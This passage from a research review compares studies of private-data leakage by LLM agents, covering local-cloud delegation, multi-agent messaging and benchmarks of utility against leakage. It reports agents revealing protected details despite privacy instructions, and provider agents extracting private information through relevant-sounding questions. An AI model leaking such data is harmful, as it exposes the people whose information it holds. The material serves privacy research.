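On the airline tasks, protecting standard identifiers (P2) lowered task completion by 20.0 points for PAAC and 24.7 points for Gemini with masking. Both then completed about 64% of tasks, but PAAC leaked 5.6% of the private attributes, compared with 47.4% for Gemini. Better detection greatly reduced leakage but didn't prevent the loss in performance.

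Part of that loss may come from changes in the cloud model's plans. Two unprotected runs of the same airline task began with the same tool 96.0% of the time, compared with 86.2% for an unprotected run and a P2 run.

On the retail tasks, privacy protection lowered PAAC's completion rate by 20.5 points at P2 and 31.3 points at P3. PAAC at P2 still completed more tasks than Gemini did with the full request (69.3% against 59.6%), because without protection it led Gemini by 30.2 points. Yuan and colleagues attribute that lead to the local model's checks on each step.

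The retail results suggest that the benefits of PAAC's structure and its sanitizer depend on each other, although Yuan and colleagues describe them as independent. The structure raised task success by about 30 points without protection, but by only about 7 points (from 28.4% to 35.1%) with pattern-based masking at P3.

### Comparing PAAC with an agent on the device

Qwen3-4B running alone on the device has a listed leak rate of 45.2% on the airline tasks at P2. An on-device agent sends nothing to a cloud model, so its leak rate should be zero. The 45.2% is close to Gemini's 47.4% with the same masking, and the two models' figures are identical on two simpler benchmarks. Qwen3-4B's figure therefore probably measures how many private values remained after masking in text that never left the device.

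Masking also lowers the on-device agent's success rate on the retail tasks, from 37.7% at P0 to 12.0% at P3. A user who keeps everything on the device has no reason to mask anything, so the fair baseline at every privacy level is the agent's P0 score.

PAAC at P2 gained 15.4 points over that baseline on the airline tasks and 31.6 on the retail tasks, with 5.6% leakage on each. That is about 2.8 and 5.6 points of task success per point of leakage, compared with about 0.5 points of quality for PAPILLON on chat requests. At P3, PAAC's ratios fall to about 0.9 and 1.3. The comparison with chat is rough because the benchmarks list different private attributes. Some of PAAC's gain may also come from having a second model check each step. A test with Qwen3-4B in both roles could measure that effect.

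### How far to trust these leak rates

These leak rates cover only private values in the original query. They show that PAAC hid most of those values, but they don't measure how well it hid private information the tools returned, which is what makes tool use hard. The exact-text search would also miss indirect disclosures, such as a note from the local model that a passenger is in her late twenties.

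PAAC's reported average accuracy is 73.2% on the airline tasks and 76.3% on the retail tasks. These averages include P0 and P1, but its average leak rate leaves them out. At P2 and P3 alone, PAAC completed about 64% of the tasks in each set.

The GAIA results are the least certain. The test had only 20 tasks, so each is worth five points, and some of the changes between levels are hard to explain as effects of privacy. Gemini's score rose by 13.4 points from P0 to P1, and PAAC's rose by 8.4 from P2 to P3. Small samples can also mislead in the airline results. PAAC's usual pair of models completed 84.7% of the airline tasks at P0 in the main test, but 100% in a separate test that compared different models. Most scores in the separate test are multiples of five, so it probably used only 20 tasks.

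GAIA scores also depend on how the cloud model plans. The figures in the table use ReAct, which plans one step at a time. A version of PAAC that pursued several lines of work at once completed 60.0% of the GAIA tasks at P3, with 21.0% leakage. Its leakage was not statistically distinguishable from that of masking, but its accuracy was clearly higher than Gemini's. Web search also complicates the scores, because in one example the agent confirmed its answer from an online discussion of the GAIA benchmark itself.

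### Numbers, names and false values

Yuan and colleagues also ran simpler tests with one type of private attribute at a time. They treated every number as private in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and every name as private in CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K leak rate | CLUTRR accuracy | CLUTRR leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone, without masking | 95.7% | 0% | 46.0% | 0% |
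| Gemini with masking | 86.0% | 9.7% | 67.7% | 39.4% |
| PAAC | 99.3% | 13.4% | 70.3% | 0.0% |

Numbers are easy to recognise by their format, and masking leaked slightly fewer of them than PAAC did. Recognising names depends more on context. In a puzzle about Clarence, Emily and Michael, the masking software replaced only Michael's name.

Delegation also helped more on the family puzzles than on the maths problems. On the puzzles, PAAC scored 24.3 points higher than the local model alone and leaked nothing. On the maths problems, it scored 3.6 points higher and leaked 13.4% of the numbers.

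The perfect result for names probably won't carry over to ordinary text, because CLUTRR puts every name in square brackets. On 1,000 more varied texts from AI4Privacy, PAAC's sanitizer failed to remove names in 14.6% of cases and credentials such as passwords in 23.4%. Its overall leak rate of 9.7% was still the lowest of the methods tested, compared with 13.3% for the best set of rules written by language models.

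*PRISM* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends low-risk requests to the cloud unchanged, keeps high-risk ones on the device and disguises those in between. Software disguises a request by replacing each private value with a random one, sometimes from a different category. A trip to New York in August with a friend called Alice becomes a trip to Bibury Town in 2006 with a friend called Monday. The cloud model writes an outline from the disguised request, and the local model uses the outline and the original request to write the reply.

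On 160 prompts, GPT-4o gave PRISM's replies an average of 6.88 out of 10, compared with 5.09 for the local model and 8.14 for the cloud model. Zhan and colleagues report no leak rate. PRISM's average includes requests that went to the cloud in full, so the test doesn't show how much the disguise itself lowered quality.

When Yuan and colleagues adapted PRISM to use tools, protection greatly reduced its success rate, from 76.0% at P0 to 49.3% at P2 on the airline tasks and from 32.5% to 10.5% on the retail tasks. PRISM still leaked 53.5% of the private attributes on the airline tasks and 28.4% on the retail tasks.

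A setting called ε controls how random the replacements are, and a higher ε keeps the true value more often. Raising ε from 0.5 to 8 left leakage on CLUTRR at about 40%, because most of it came from names that the software never found. On GSM8K, leakage stayed between 23.7% and 25.5%, and accuracy between 61.7% and 70.0%.

To reach even these accuracy figures, the device had to run each tool twice, once with false values for the cloud model to read and once with real values for the answer. With only the false-value run, accuracy on GSM8K fell below 4%, because the device couldn't convert a result calculated from false numbers back into the right answer, as with Alice's 520 dollars.

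Replacing real figures with false ones can work if the remote model returns a method instead of an answer. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative LLM Numerical Reasoning with Local Data Protection*, tested this on questions about financial documents. In their example, an airline spent $9,896 million on fuel, which was 23.6% of its operating expenses, and the task is to find its total operating expenses. A local model changes the topic to advertising revenue but keeps the same calculation. Software then replaces the figures with 19,470 and 35%. GPT-4o writes a short program for the disguised question, and the local device runs it with the original figures to get $41,932 million.

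With Llama 3.2 3B as the local model, this method reached 90.1% of GPT-4o's own accuracy on FinQA, a benchmark of such questions. The local model reached 54.0% alone, or 68.6% when it answered seven times and took the most common answer. An LLM judge found information from the original in 5.9% of the disguised questions.

Accuracy depended on running GPT-4o's program directly. When the local model instead read the program and worked out the answer itself, leakage did not change, but accuracy fell to 65.0% of GPT-4o's, which was lower than the local model's accuracy without any help.

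Zhang and colleagues also found a direct trade-off when they varied the amount of training data for the model that changes the topic. On a second benchmark, training it on 5,762 examples instead of 800 cut leakage from 9.2% to 5.5%, but relative accuracy fell from 74.3% to 70.6%. With less training, the model sometimes changed the question only slightly, which preserved both the logic and the private information.

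### When the remote model supplies expertise

Medical questions are a harder test for placeholders because a diagnosis may depend on facts the patient wants to hide. Yuan and colleagues tested PAAC on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, where it scored 88.7% without protection and 87.7% with the patient's profile protected. It leaked 16.6% of the private attributes. Gemini with masking scored 69.0% and leaked 53.9%.

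One question describes a 61-year-old man with kidney problems after a heart procedure. PAAC replaced his age, earlier conditions and medicines with placeholders, but an unusual biopsy finding stayed in the text. The cloud model identified the likely disease mainly from that finding. Protection may reduce accuracy only slightly when the clue that matters most isn't private, but a question that depended on his medicines would be harder to answer.

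MedQA was one of 17 further benchmarks, which also cover maths, science, finance and general knowledge. PAAC was more accurate than Gemini with masking on all 17, but it leaked more on 14 of them. It also scored higher than the local model alone on every benchmark, by between 2.4 points (on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions) and 44.7 points (on MedQA).

On history questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the local model scored 91.3% alone. PAAC raised this to 98.3% but leaked 41.7% of the listed attributes. These attributes were public facts such as years and cities, so the leak rate mainly measures how completely PAAC could hide a whole category of words and provides little evidence about harm to a user.

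Search tools can partly make up for knowledge that the cloud model can't use. In one example, the task was to find which US state produces the most peaches. PAAC hid both "U.S. state" and "peaches", and the cloud model generated a search query with the placeholders. The device searched for the real words and found California. This works for searchable facts, but clinical judgement often requires the specialist to know something about the patient.

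Wang and colleagues tested that situation in PrivMeSA, using records of emergency department visits. For each visit, the local model predicts the main diagnosis and whether the patient will go home or stay in hospital. For patients who stay, it also predicts whether the hospital will record a procedure. The local model can consult three remote specialists, all running on GPT-5.6-Luna. These specialists interpret test results, suggest diagnoses or predict what will happen to the patient. Two of them also request personal information, such as the patient's employer or household.

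The table gives results with Gemma 4 12B as the local model. Mean accuracy is the average over the three predictions, and the last column gives the share of cases in which the local model sent at least one invented personal detail. The 0% and 100% values follow from what each system sends.

| System | Mean accuracy | Diagnosis accuracy | Cases with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model alone, untrained | 48.5% | 20.8% | 0% |
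| Local model alone, trained on the tasks | 56.2% | 30.5% | 0% |
| PAPILLON | 52.6% | 34.0% | 21.2% |
| Untrained model consulting specialists | 56.4% | 34.0% | 94.3% |
| PrivMeSA | 59.2% | 38.0% | 0.9% |
| Remote model with the full record | 62.3% | 43.0% | 100% |

PrivMeSA scored 10.7 points higher than the untrained local model. Training the local model added 7.7 of those points without sending anything to the specialists, and consulting them added the other 3.0. Consulting helped most with diagnosis, where it added 7.5 points. In predicting whether a patient would go home, the trained local model did slightly better alone, at 71.3% against 69.2% with the specialists.

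The untrained model was prompted never to reveal the patient's employer, address or relatives, even if a specialist asked, but it still sent a personal detail in 94.3% of cases. With Granite 4.2 8B as the local model, PrivMeSA's training reduced this rate from 98.0% to 0.2%.

This privacy does not appear to have reduced accuracy. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues trained one version to be both accurate and private, and another only to be accurate. The two versions had almost the same training accuracy, at 50.2% and 49.9%, but the private version sent a personal detail in 6.6% of cases and the other in 40.1%.

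This result is less surprising because the invented jobs and relatives couldn't help predict the recorded diagnosis. A real patient's job might matter, for example if it involved exposure to chemicals. The training also discouraged the model from sending clinical facts that could identify someone, such as an exact age, and accuracy still held up, which is better evidence that the specialists could manage with less information.

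PrivMeSA also saves general lessons from past consultations and checks them before it contacts a specialist. In a test on 897 visits, this memory reduced messages per case from 7.02 to 5.98, with equal or slightly higher accuracy. Reusing advice avoids some disclosures without withholding information that a specialist needs.

The low leak rate depends on what the specialists ask for during training. Wang and colleagues trained another version with specialists that never requested personal information, then tested it with specialists that did. This version's mean accuracy was 58.8%, almost the same as PrivMeSA's, but it sent a personal detail in 80.8% of cases.

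## Do more agents leak more?

Splitting a task among several agents creates new places for private data to appear, mainly the messages between agents and any memory they share. Whether the system leaks more depends on what each agent can read and whether those places count as outside the trust boundary.

### One agent compared with two

In AgentLeak, El Yagoubi and colleagues compared a single agent with a pair of agents, a coordinator and a worker. They wrote 1,000 scenarios, divided equally between healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, and ran each with five models, once in each arrangement. Leaving out 21 incomplete runs gave 4,979 comparisons.

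AgentLeak can record seven channels: final outputs, agent-to-agent messages, shared memory, tool inputs, tool outputs, logs and saved files. The main experiment measured only the first three. The figures below are the shares of runs that leaked at least one forbidden field.

| Channel | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Agent-to-agent messages | None exist | 68.8% |
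| Shared memory | None exists | 46.7% |
| Any of the three | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Final outputs leaked less often with two agents, but messages between the agents leaked so often that the total leak rate rose by 25.7 percentage points. An audit of the final output alone would miss about 61% of the runs that leaked.

That proportion varies widely between models. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures.

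| Model | Final output leaked | Messages leaked | Leaking runs that an output audit would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 45% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 51% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked the least in both channels, but an output audit would miss a larger share of its leaks than of any other model's. All five models date from 2024, so current models may leak at quite different rates.

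The 43.2% and 68.9% figures are also not directly comparable, because the first counts one channel for the single agent and the second counts three for the pair. A single agent can also leak through tool calls and logs. In a separate sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents sent unnecessary private data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, and logs leaked even more often. Counting those channels for both arrangements could narrow the gap considerably.

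The cause of the fall in final-output leakage is also uncertain. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that it may come partly from the prompts, since the coordinator received a more structured version of the task than the single agent did. Giving the single agent the same structured prompt would test this.

Attacks don't explain the high leak rate in messages. Half the scenarios had no attacker, and messages leaked in 69.3% of those runs, compared with 70.6% under weak attacks and 66.3% under strong ones. The paper also reports message leak rates of only 28% to 35% for four popular agent frameworks without an attacker. It attributes the gap between those rates and the main experiment's 68.8% to attacks, but the 69.3% rate without an attacker rules that out. Something else must differ between the two tests, perhaps the choice of scenarios.

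The same caution applies to the reported attack success rate of 79.9%. An attack counts as successful if any forbidden field leaks through any channel, and such a leak also occurs in most ordinary runs.

### Is sharing inside a trusted system a leak?

If one organisation runs both agents on its own servers, no outsider sees the messages between them, so arguably only leaks in the final output matter. By that measure, adding a second agent reduced leakage from 43.2% to 27.2%.

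El Yagoubi and colleagues still count needless internal sharing as a leak. They cite the GDPR, Quebec's privacy law and the "minimum necessary" standard in HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

They do not claim that every such message breaches confidentiality, and they accept that an organisation might tolerate internal oversharing if it fully trusts its agents and secures its logs. The 68.9% is therefore best read as the share of runs that broke a minimisation rule. It is weak evidence of how often private data reached someone who could misuse it.

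The objection is much weaker when the agents have different owners. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) points out that a message between agents from two organisations crosses a trust boundary, and that each organisation sees only its own side of the exchange.

### What it costs to protect internal messages

Defences that inspect only the final output don't reduce leakage through internal channels. In a set of scenarios without attackers, an output filter cut final-output leakage from 48% to 1%, but internal leakage stayed at 31%. Instructing the agents to protect privacy cut output leakage to 19% and internal leakage only to 29%. El Yagoubi and colleagues chose these scenarios to put heavy pressure on defences. Before any defence was applied, final outputs leaked more than internal channels, the reverse of the main result, so which channel leaks more depends partly on the task.

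They then built a filter that masked every field in messages and shared memory that the task didn't require. In 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4% and task success from 78.6% to 73.9%, a loss of about one point of task success for every six points of leakage prevented. The 95% interval for the loss in task success is 1.2 to 8.2 points.

A stricter policy seems to have hurt task success much more. When agents could share no sensitive data at all, task success in 50 other scenarios was only 35% to 65%. The paper gives no baseline for those scenarios, so the size of the drop is unclear. A larger drop would make sense, though, because a booking agent can work without a patient's diagnosis but not without their name.

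### Passing a secret down a chain

AgentLeak's results come from pairs of agents, so they can't show how leakage changes as more agents are added. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied a longer sequence of agents in *PRISM: Generation-Time Detection and Mitigation of Secret Leakage in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*. Their PRISM is a leak detector, unrelated to the PRISM system that routes requests between local and cloud models.

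Four agents worked in turn as planner, researcher, coder and executor, each running on a different small model with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every agent added its output to a shared text that all later agents could read. The secrets were credentials, such as passwords and API keys, that agents could come across while using their tools. Without a defence, 71.2% of 2,000 tasks leaked at least one secret. The rate was only slightly higher when the request put high pressure on the agents to reveal secrets (73.5%) than when the pressure was low (70.4%).

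A short calculation shows why a long sequence is risky. Suppose a secret enters the shared text and *n* agents then take their turns. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the first agent repeats the secret, *q*₂ the chance that the next one does given that the first did not, and so on. The chance that nobody repeats it is

(1 − *q*₁) × (1 − *q*₂) × … × (1 − *q*ₙ)

If each of these chances is at least *d*, every factor is at most 1 − *d*, so

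chance that at least one agent repeats the secret ≥ 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

With *d* = 0.1 and four agents, the result is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. With ten agents it is 65%.

Tapwal and colleagues present a similar formula for agents that leak independently. They call this assumption conservative because an agent that repeats a secret makes later agents more likely to repeat it too, but it is not conservative if the formula uses each agent's overall leak rate. If four agents each leak in 10% of runs, at least one leaks in 34% of runs when they leak independently, but in only 10% when they always leak in the same runs. Later agents that repeat a secret add copies of it, but they cannot affect whether the first leak occurs.

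The version above doesn't assume independence, because each *q* is the chance of a leak given that none has happened yet. It still requires every agent to have a chance of at least *d* of repeating the secret, which would fail if some agents never handle that kind of data.

The bound also covers a leak by any agent, but the paper's formal definition counts only secrets in the final output. The final agent may leave out a secret that earlier agents repeated, so a longer sequence can increase internal exposure without increasing leakage in the final output. AgentLeak's results with one and two agents fit that pattern.

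Tapwal and colleagues report that the leak rate rose steadily as they lengthened the sequence from one agent to four, but don't give the rates. Repetition may not be the only reason for the rise. In a smaller set of tasks, secrets first entered through the researcher's tools in 14 cases and the coder's in 6, and never through the planner's or executor's. If the experiment added agents in their usual order, the second agent, the researcher, would have been the most likely to fetch a secret.

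*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives another reason to test the whole system. It measures leakage by mutual information, or how much an agent's output reduces uncertainty about its private data. Its analysis shows that a sequence of agents can leak far more than the limit set for each one, because later agents reuse and transform what earlier ones produced.

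The PRISM detector is meant to stop a secret while an agent is still writing it. When a model copies a stored string, its probabilities for each next token become unusually concentrated. The detector combines this signal with how closely the text resembles a credential, then masks the text or stops the output. With the detector running, no tasks leaked a secret, compared with 15.0% of tasks under the best alternative.

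Two of the paper's other figures are less convincing. The paper gives the detector's recall as 71.2%, although the detector stopped every leak. The share of tasks that leaked without a defence is also 71.2%, so the calculation seems to divide by all tasks instead of the leaking ones. The paper also reports that 89.3% of outputs passed through unmodified, but removing secrets should have changed at least the 71.2% of outputs that contained them. The 89.3% is therefore weak evidence that the detector preserves useful work.

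### Who can talk to whom

When agents work in sequence on a shared text, every later agent can read everything in it. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested groups in which each agent saw only the replies of the agents it was connected to. In each group, four to six agents discussed a general question, such as the purpose of the identifier on an adoption certificate. One agent also held a private document, such as a particular child's certificate, and another tried to collect its details.

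The 25 tasks included 104 private details in total. The leak rate is the share of these details that the collecting agent's last message contained or clearly implied after up to ten rounds. In a complete graph, every agent is connected to every other agent. In a chain, the agents form a line and each is connected only to its neighbours. In a tree, the connections branch out from one agent.

| Model | Complete, 4 agents | Complete, 6 agents | Chain, 4 agents | Chain, 6 agents | Tree, 4 agents | Tree, 6 agents |
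|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% | 25.3% | 19.2% | 13.0% | 17.5% | 15.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.5% | 18.7% | 11.9% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 4.5% | 3.2% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.3% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.1% | 6.6% | 5.3% |

Complete graphs leaked most with Llama and DeepSeek. The pattern was much weaker with the two GPT models, and GPT-4o-mini leaked slightly more in trees than in complete graphs at both sizes shown. Differences this small may be chance, because DeepSeek's leak rate in complete graphs of six agents ranged from 14.7% to 22.8% depending on the collecting agent's position, even though all positions in a complete graph are equivalent.

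Distance from the private document had a clearer effect. In a six-agent chain running on Llama, with the document at one end, the collecting agent recovered 21.8% of the details from the next position. The rate fell to 13.5% two steps away, then to 6.4%, 3.5% and finally 1.3% at the far end. Each extra step cut the rate by between a third and two thirds.

Liu, Cao and colleagues found slightly less leakage in larger groups and suggest that the agents may check one another. In Llama's chains, the average leak rate fell from 19.2% with four agents to 13.0% with six, mostly because the larger chain includes pairs of agents that are further apart. For the six pairs of positions tested in both chains, the average fell only from 19.2% to 18.1%. In complete graphs, where distance doesn't change, adding agents had no consistent effect, as Llama leaked less with six agents than with four and DeepSeek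 leaked more.

These results are compatible with the bound for a sequence. A longer line has more agents that could repeat a secret, but where agents see only their neighbours' replies, the secret reaches the far end only if every agent in between passes it on. Adding agents can therefore raise the chance that at least one of them leaks the secret while lowering the chance that a particular distant agent receives it.

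Dates, times and locations leaked most, names leaked rarely, and regulated identifiers such as social security numbers almost never leaked. Most leaks happened in the first two or three rounds.

### Several users sharing one system

When colleagues share a set of agents, an internal message can expose one person's information to another, even though the same company owns the whole system. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) tested this with 265 workplace scenarios, such as scheduling meetings and planning hospital discharges, and eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. There were no attackers, and every task could be solved correctly without revealing anything inappropriate.

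Each fact in a scenario has one label for whether the task needs it and another for who may know it. A manager scheduling a meeting needs to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. Human reviewers agreed with 86.5% of the need labels and 80.6% of the access labels.

Gupta and colleagues compared three arrangements: one agent serving everyone, one agent per user with a coordinator passing messages between them, and one agent per user with the agents talking directly to each other. All the agents had strong instructions to protect privacy. The table shows the average results across the eight models.

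| Arrangement | Inappropriate facts shared | Restricted facts that reached the wrong user | Necessary facts gathered | Tasks solved correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 36.8% | 100% | 96.0% | 71.9% |
| One agent per user, with a coordinator | 26.4% | 15.3% | 70.0% | 48.9% |
| One agent per user, talking directly | 19.0% | 16.3% | 56.9% | 53.4% |

The 100% is true by definition, because every user has access to the single agent and that agent has all the information. In the two leakage columns, a fact counts as leaked if it leaked in any of three runs, while the other two columns show averages across the runs.

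Separate agents shared fewer inappropriate facts than the single agent, but also fewer necessary ones. With a coordinator, both fell by a little over a quarter, so on average the agents shared less but were no more selective. They were somewhat more selective when they communicated directly, as inappropriate sharing fell by 48% and the gathering of necessary facts by 41%.

The averages hide large differences between models. With direct communication, Claude Fable 5.1 shared 11.4% of inappropriate facts, down from 40.3% as a single agent, and solved 71.1% of tasks, down from 83.3%. GPT-6 Astra's inappropriate sharing fell only from 19.3% to 11.9%, and its task success fell from 76.3% to 41.9%. Kimi K2.5 shared more inappropriate facts with a coordinator (57.9%) than as a single agent (49.5%).

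No arrangement was reliable. Depending on the model and arrangement, 79.6% to 100% of runs either leaked information or failed to gather a fact the task needed.

Shared memory helped agents gather the facts they needed but exposed more restricted facts to the wrong users. Gupta and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol agents that communicated directly both a private memory and a shared one, and tested them with three levels of privacy instruction. With these memories, the agents gathered 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points more of the necessary facts, and their messages contained fewer inappropriate facts. But the share of restricted facts exposed to the wrong user rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%. The agents sent fewer messages because they could read from the shared memory, where every user's agent could see what the others had written.

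The models most often leaked facts that looked relevant. As a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol shared 0.2% of personal details unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to a necessary fact, such as the reason for an absence. It also shared 42.9% of facts that seemed relevant to the decision but weren't. Adding PrivacyChecker, an existing tool that filters the agent's output, reduced the model's overall rate of inappropriate sharing from 24.8% to about 6%, but it also reduced the proportion of necessary facts the model gathered from 97.0% to 77.9%.

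## When agents must share information to finish a task, do better performers leak more?

An agent that reports to other people on a user's behalf must share some information to do its job. In an example from *CI-Work*, a manager asks an agent to send an employee, Ethan, a summary of the problems in his recent code. The manager's records also mention a possible delay to Ethan's promotion. If the agent forwards everything, Ethan learns about the possible delay, which the manager has not yet decided to share.

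Each task in these tests has two lists of facts, those the recipient needs and private ones the recipient shouldn't get. Utility is often the share of necessary facts the agent conveys, and leakage is the share of private facts it reveals. An agent that says nothing in these tests scores zero on both, whereas a local model can answer a chat request well without sending anything.

Sometimes the agent must also decide how much detail to give. *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes a home buyer whose partner's parents visit every month from Vancouver. An estate agent needs to know that the buyer wants room for guests, but not who they are, where they live or how often they come.

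A perfect agent could convey every necessary fact in *CI-Work* and leak nothing, because the necessary and private facts never overlap. *MAGPIE* (2025) instead uses negotiations in which the private facts affect the outcome. The agents could solve every task if they knew each other's private facts, but they might not be able to without revealing them.

### Evidence that utility and leakage rise together

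*MAGPIE* contains 200 negotiations on subjects such as academic admissions and resource allocation, and none of the agents is malicious. *MAGPIE* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked up to 50.7% of the sensitive information and GPT-5 up to 35.1%, even when explicitly instructed not to reveal it.

The agents also struggled to agree or finish the tasks. In an earlier version of *MAGPIE* with 158 tasks, agents agreed on a solution 51% of the time and met 29.7% of the tasks' constraints on average, yet they leaked private data in 55.27% of cases. Agents can therefore leak a great deal and still perform badly. No correlation between leakage and success is reported, so these results don't show that better performers leak more.

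Gomaa and colleagues make a more direct comparison, using a benchmark in which an assistant plans a trip, a home purchase or an insurance package by talking to a service provider's agent. The provider's agent also tries to extract private details by asking questions that sound relevant to the plan. The benchmark has 12 users and 611 such attacks, and an attack succeeds if the targeted information appears in the assistant's messages.

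The table shows results for travel planning. Coverage is the share of the plan's required parts that the assistant completed, and the rating measures how well its choices suited the user.

| Model | Successful attacks | Coverage | Rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 96.6% | 8.07 |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 99.1% | 8.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 90.5% | 7.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 95.2% | 8.12 |
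| o3-mini | 53.4% | 75.5% | 7.21 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 65.3% | 7.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 83.1% | 7.19 |

The paper's headline range of 37% to 88% combines figures from different sets of tests. For travel alone, the range is 27.6% to 88.5%.

Models with higher coverage tended to leak more. The correlation is 0.72, but with only seven models the 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.96. Some pairs of models don't fit the pattern. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 produced plans of almost equal quality, yet attacks succeeded far more often against GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Flash covered more of the plan than Claude Haiku 3.5 and leaked slightly less.

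Assistants had the most difficulty protecting information that was useful to the task in a vaguer form, such as the parents' visits. In the insurance and property tests, attacks on such information succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 at least 90% of the time, compared with 58% to 72% for information unrelated to the task.

*CI-Work* has no attacker. Each of its 125 office tasks comes with four necessary facts and four private ones, and an LLM judge checks which of them appear in the agent's final message. The nine models conveyed between 53.1% and 96.2% of the necessary facts and leaked between 6.1% and 26.7% of the private ones. The case-level leak rate was higher, at 15.8% to 50.9%.

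*CI-Work* reports a correlation of 0.40 between conveyance and leakage. Each data point is one model's result for one direction of communication, such as from staff to managers. Differences in conveyance therefore account for about 16% of the variation in leakage.

The tendency for better performers to leak more comes mostly from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which conveyed the fewest necessary facts and leaked the fewest private ones. Across the nine models' average scores, the correlation between conveying necessary facts and leaking private ones is 0.54, but it falls to 0.13 without those two. Among the others, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B both conveyed 87% to 88% of the necessary facts, but GPT-4o leaked 8.8% of the private ones and Qwen leaked 22.0%.

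Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Loose Lips*, found a much closer link. They simulated conversations between two agents, each with access to its own user's personal details. One agent, the sender, contacts the other for a purpose such as negotiating with a landlord. Pairing ten invented users across 49 tasks gave 4,410 combinations. They measured completeness as the share of necessary attributes the sender reveals, and leakage as the share of inappropriate ones it states in full.

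Of the seven senders, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest completeness (25.7%) and the lowest leakage (0.9%). Qwen3-4B-Thinking was highest on both, at 40.5% and 4.0%. Across the seven models, the correlation between average completeness and average leakage is 0.92. The leak rates look small partly because each user has 147 attributes on average. If 100 of them were inappropriate for a task, a rate of 4% would mean four leaked details.

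Sharma and colleagues conclude that the link between capability and leakage is a structural feature of current agents. Their evidence is limited because all seven models tested are open-weight and come from two families, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1.

### Models that do well on both

*POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 7,852 synthetic cases from ten fields, including medicine and recruitment. Each model receives a document, a task and a written privacy policy. An outside model then asks it for attributes necessary for the task and attributes protected by the policy, using tactics that range from a single direct request to a gradual series of questions. Utility is the share of necessary attributes that appear in the conversation, and leakage is the share of protected attributes that do.

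Several models scored well on both privacy and utility. The strongest withheld over 99% of protected attributes. GLM-5.1 had the best overall score (the average of privacy and utility), 94.6 out of 100, so it must have shared at least 89.2% of the necessary attributes even if its privacy was perfect. SmolLM3-3B did worse on both, leaking 53.7% of protected attributes and sharing 78.1% of necessary ones.

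More capable models also tended to leak less. Across the 20 models with published scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the score's correlation with privacy was 0.75. Its correlation with utility was −0.29, too weak to distinguish from zero.

This is the opposite of what Gomaa and colleagues found, and the written policy may be part of the reason. Capable models are generally good at following explicit rules, whereas the assistants planning trips and home purchases mostly had to judge for themselves what to withhold. *CI-Work* suggests a similar explanation for its finding that larger versions of GPT-4.1 conveyed more but also leaked more. It also suggests that smaller models may leak less because they overlook sensitive details in long documents. But explicit instructions don't always prevent leaks, as the leak rates in *MAGPIE* show.

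Zheng and colleagues' scoring relies on text matching, so it misses paraphrases. A missed paraphrase lowers the measured leak rate if the attribute is protected and the measured utility if it is necessary. Llama 3.3 70B kept 98.3% of protected attributes private and shared only 74.7% of necessary ones, but it may have paraphrased some of the attributes it appeared to withhold. A general habit of paraphrasing wouldn't explain GLM-5.1's results, because it would have lowered measured utility too.

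Guo and colleagues also found that high task success doesn't require high leakage. They checked that each of the 936 workplace tasks in AgentCIScope could be completed using only the public information. In one task, a manager asked for an update on job candidates, and GPT-6 Astra included a note about an applicant's criminal record.

The 12 agents completed 93.8% to 99.3% of the tasks, and their case-level leak rates ranged from 32.5% to 94.4%. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had the lowest leak rate and completed 97.1% of the tasks, while Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest and completed 99.0%.

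The agents' leak rates also depended on the framework, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. The table shows the four models that Guo and colleagues tested in two frameworks.

| Model | Framework | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% |
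| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% |
| Kimi K3 | OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Google ADK | 98.2% | 92.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | OpenAI Agents SDK | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | Google ADK | 95.5% | 87.3% |

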